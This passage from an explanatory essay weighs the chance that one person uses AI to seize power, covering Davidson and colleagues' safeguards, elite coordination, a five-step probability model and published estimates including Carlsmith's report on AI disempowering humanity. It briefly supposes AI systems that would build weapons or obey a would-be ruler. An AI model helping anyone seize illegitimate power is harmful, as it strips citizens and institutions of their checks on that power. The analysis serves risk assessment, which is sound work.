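Refusal could be a better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the plotter's judgement. Davidson and colleagues suggest, more tentatively than they make most of their proposals, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Testers could check this rule more easily than a general duty to obey the law. But a president or chief executive may have the authority to order weapons without it. They would then need engineers willing to build those weapons, or AI systems that would build them instead.

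### Powerful people who see it coming

Generals, judges, party leaders and rival executives have a lot to lose if one person takes control. Davidson and colleagues see this as a reason for hope. As long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even the most powerful people should want rules that stop anyone from doing it. If a hundred people each had a 1% chance of becoming the ruler, each would have a 99% chance of living under someone else.

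Once one of them pulls ahead, he loses that reason to support the rules. Agreement is therefore easiest early on, but at that point the danger still seems speculative and few people want to spend effort on it. Davidson and colleagues expect some early rules to survive, because a leader can't change them alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

Foreseeing the risk can also make it worse. A party that fears its opponents will use AI to seize power may put its own loyalists in charge of AI projects, or act first, and each side would believe it was preventing a coup.

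Even people who see the danger have to act together to stop it, and each step towards a seizure may look too small to justify a confrontation. The Russian oligarchs had money, television channels and plenty of warning, and Putin still subdued them one at a time. Rival executives who watched a competitor gain control of military AI might do better, since they could warn the government and offer it another supplier. If the president were gaining control, they would have to appeal to a legislature or court willing to oppose him.

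### Five steps, several routes

Much of the disagreement about probability comes from how people break the question down. Suppose a seizure of power requires five things:

- AI becomes able to replace the people a plotter would need.
- He gets control of enough of it.
- It does what he wants.
- He decides to try.
- Nobody stops him before his rule is secure.

As an illustration, if each of the five steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Many people would find it hard to say whether a particular step deserved 50% or 80%, yet using one figure rather than the other for all five steps changes the answer about tenfold.

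Most of the sceptical arguments lower the probability of one or two of these steps. The rapid spread of AI and slow institutions make it harder to get control of enough AI, while unreliability makes the AI less likely to obey and people less likely to dare to try. Several modest objections can therefore make a seizure much less likely overall, even if none is decisive.

More routes raise it again. If there are three independent routes, each with five steps at 50%, the chance that at least one succeeds is

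1 − (1 − 0.031)³, or about 9%.

But the routes share some of their steps. If AI never becomes capable enough, for instance, most of them fail together.

| | Each step 50% | Each step 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 3% | 33% |
| Three independent routes | 9% | 70% |
| Three routes that share one step | 9% | 64% |
| Three routes that share three steps | 7% | 49% |

A shared cause can also link the steps within a route, and this raises the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world turns out to be permissive, with weak courts and very fast AI progress, so that each step has an 80% chance. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. The average for any single step is still 50%, but the chance of all five is

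0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 16%.

That is more than five times the 3% that comes from multiplying the averages. A president who has already packed the courts is more likely to get control of military AI and to keep power afterwards, so this kind of link seems realistic.

### Published estimates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same method in a 2021 report on a related risk, that AI systems pursuing their own goals would permanently disempower humanity. He multiplied his probabilities for six steps and got about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that splitting a claim into many steps tends to lower the final estimate, because people seldom give a step 95% or more, even when the earlier steps would make it almost certain.

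Another way to estimate the risk is from the historical record. Suppose 30 rich democracies have each gone 60 years without a successful coup, which makes 1,800 country-years. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate is then probably below 3 in 1,800, or one in 600 a year. A single country's chance over ten years would be less than about 1.7%. These are round numbers, and they leave out self-coups. They also come from a period when all soldiers were human, so the rate may not hold if AI can replace them.

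Davidson's estimate of about 10% for the United States must therefore come mostly from what AI would change, or from the chance that a president, rather than soldiers, would seize power. He gave the two steps he thought doubtful about a 40% chance each, or 16% together, which implies about a 63% chance for the remaining conditions combined. If those conditions stayed at 63%, giving the two doubtful steps 20% each would lower his estimate to 2.5%, and giving them 60% each would raise it to 22.5%.
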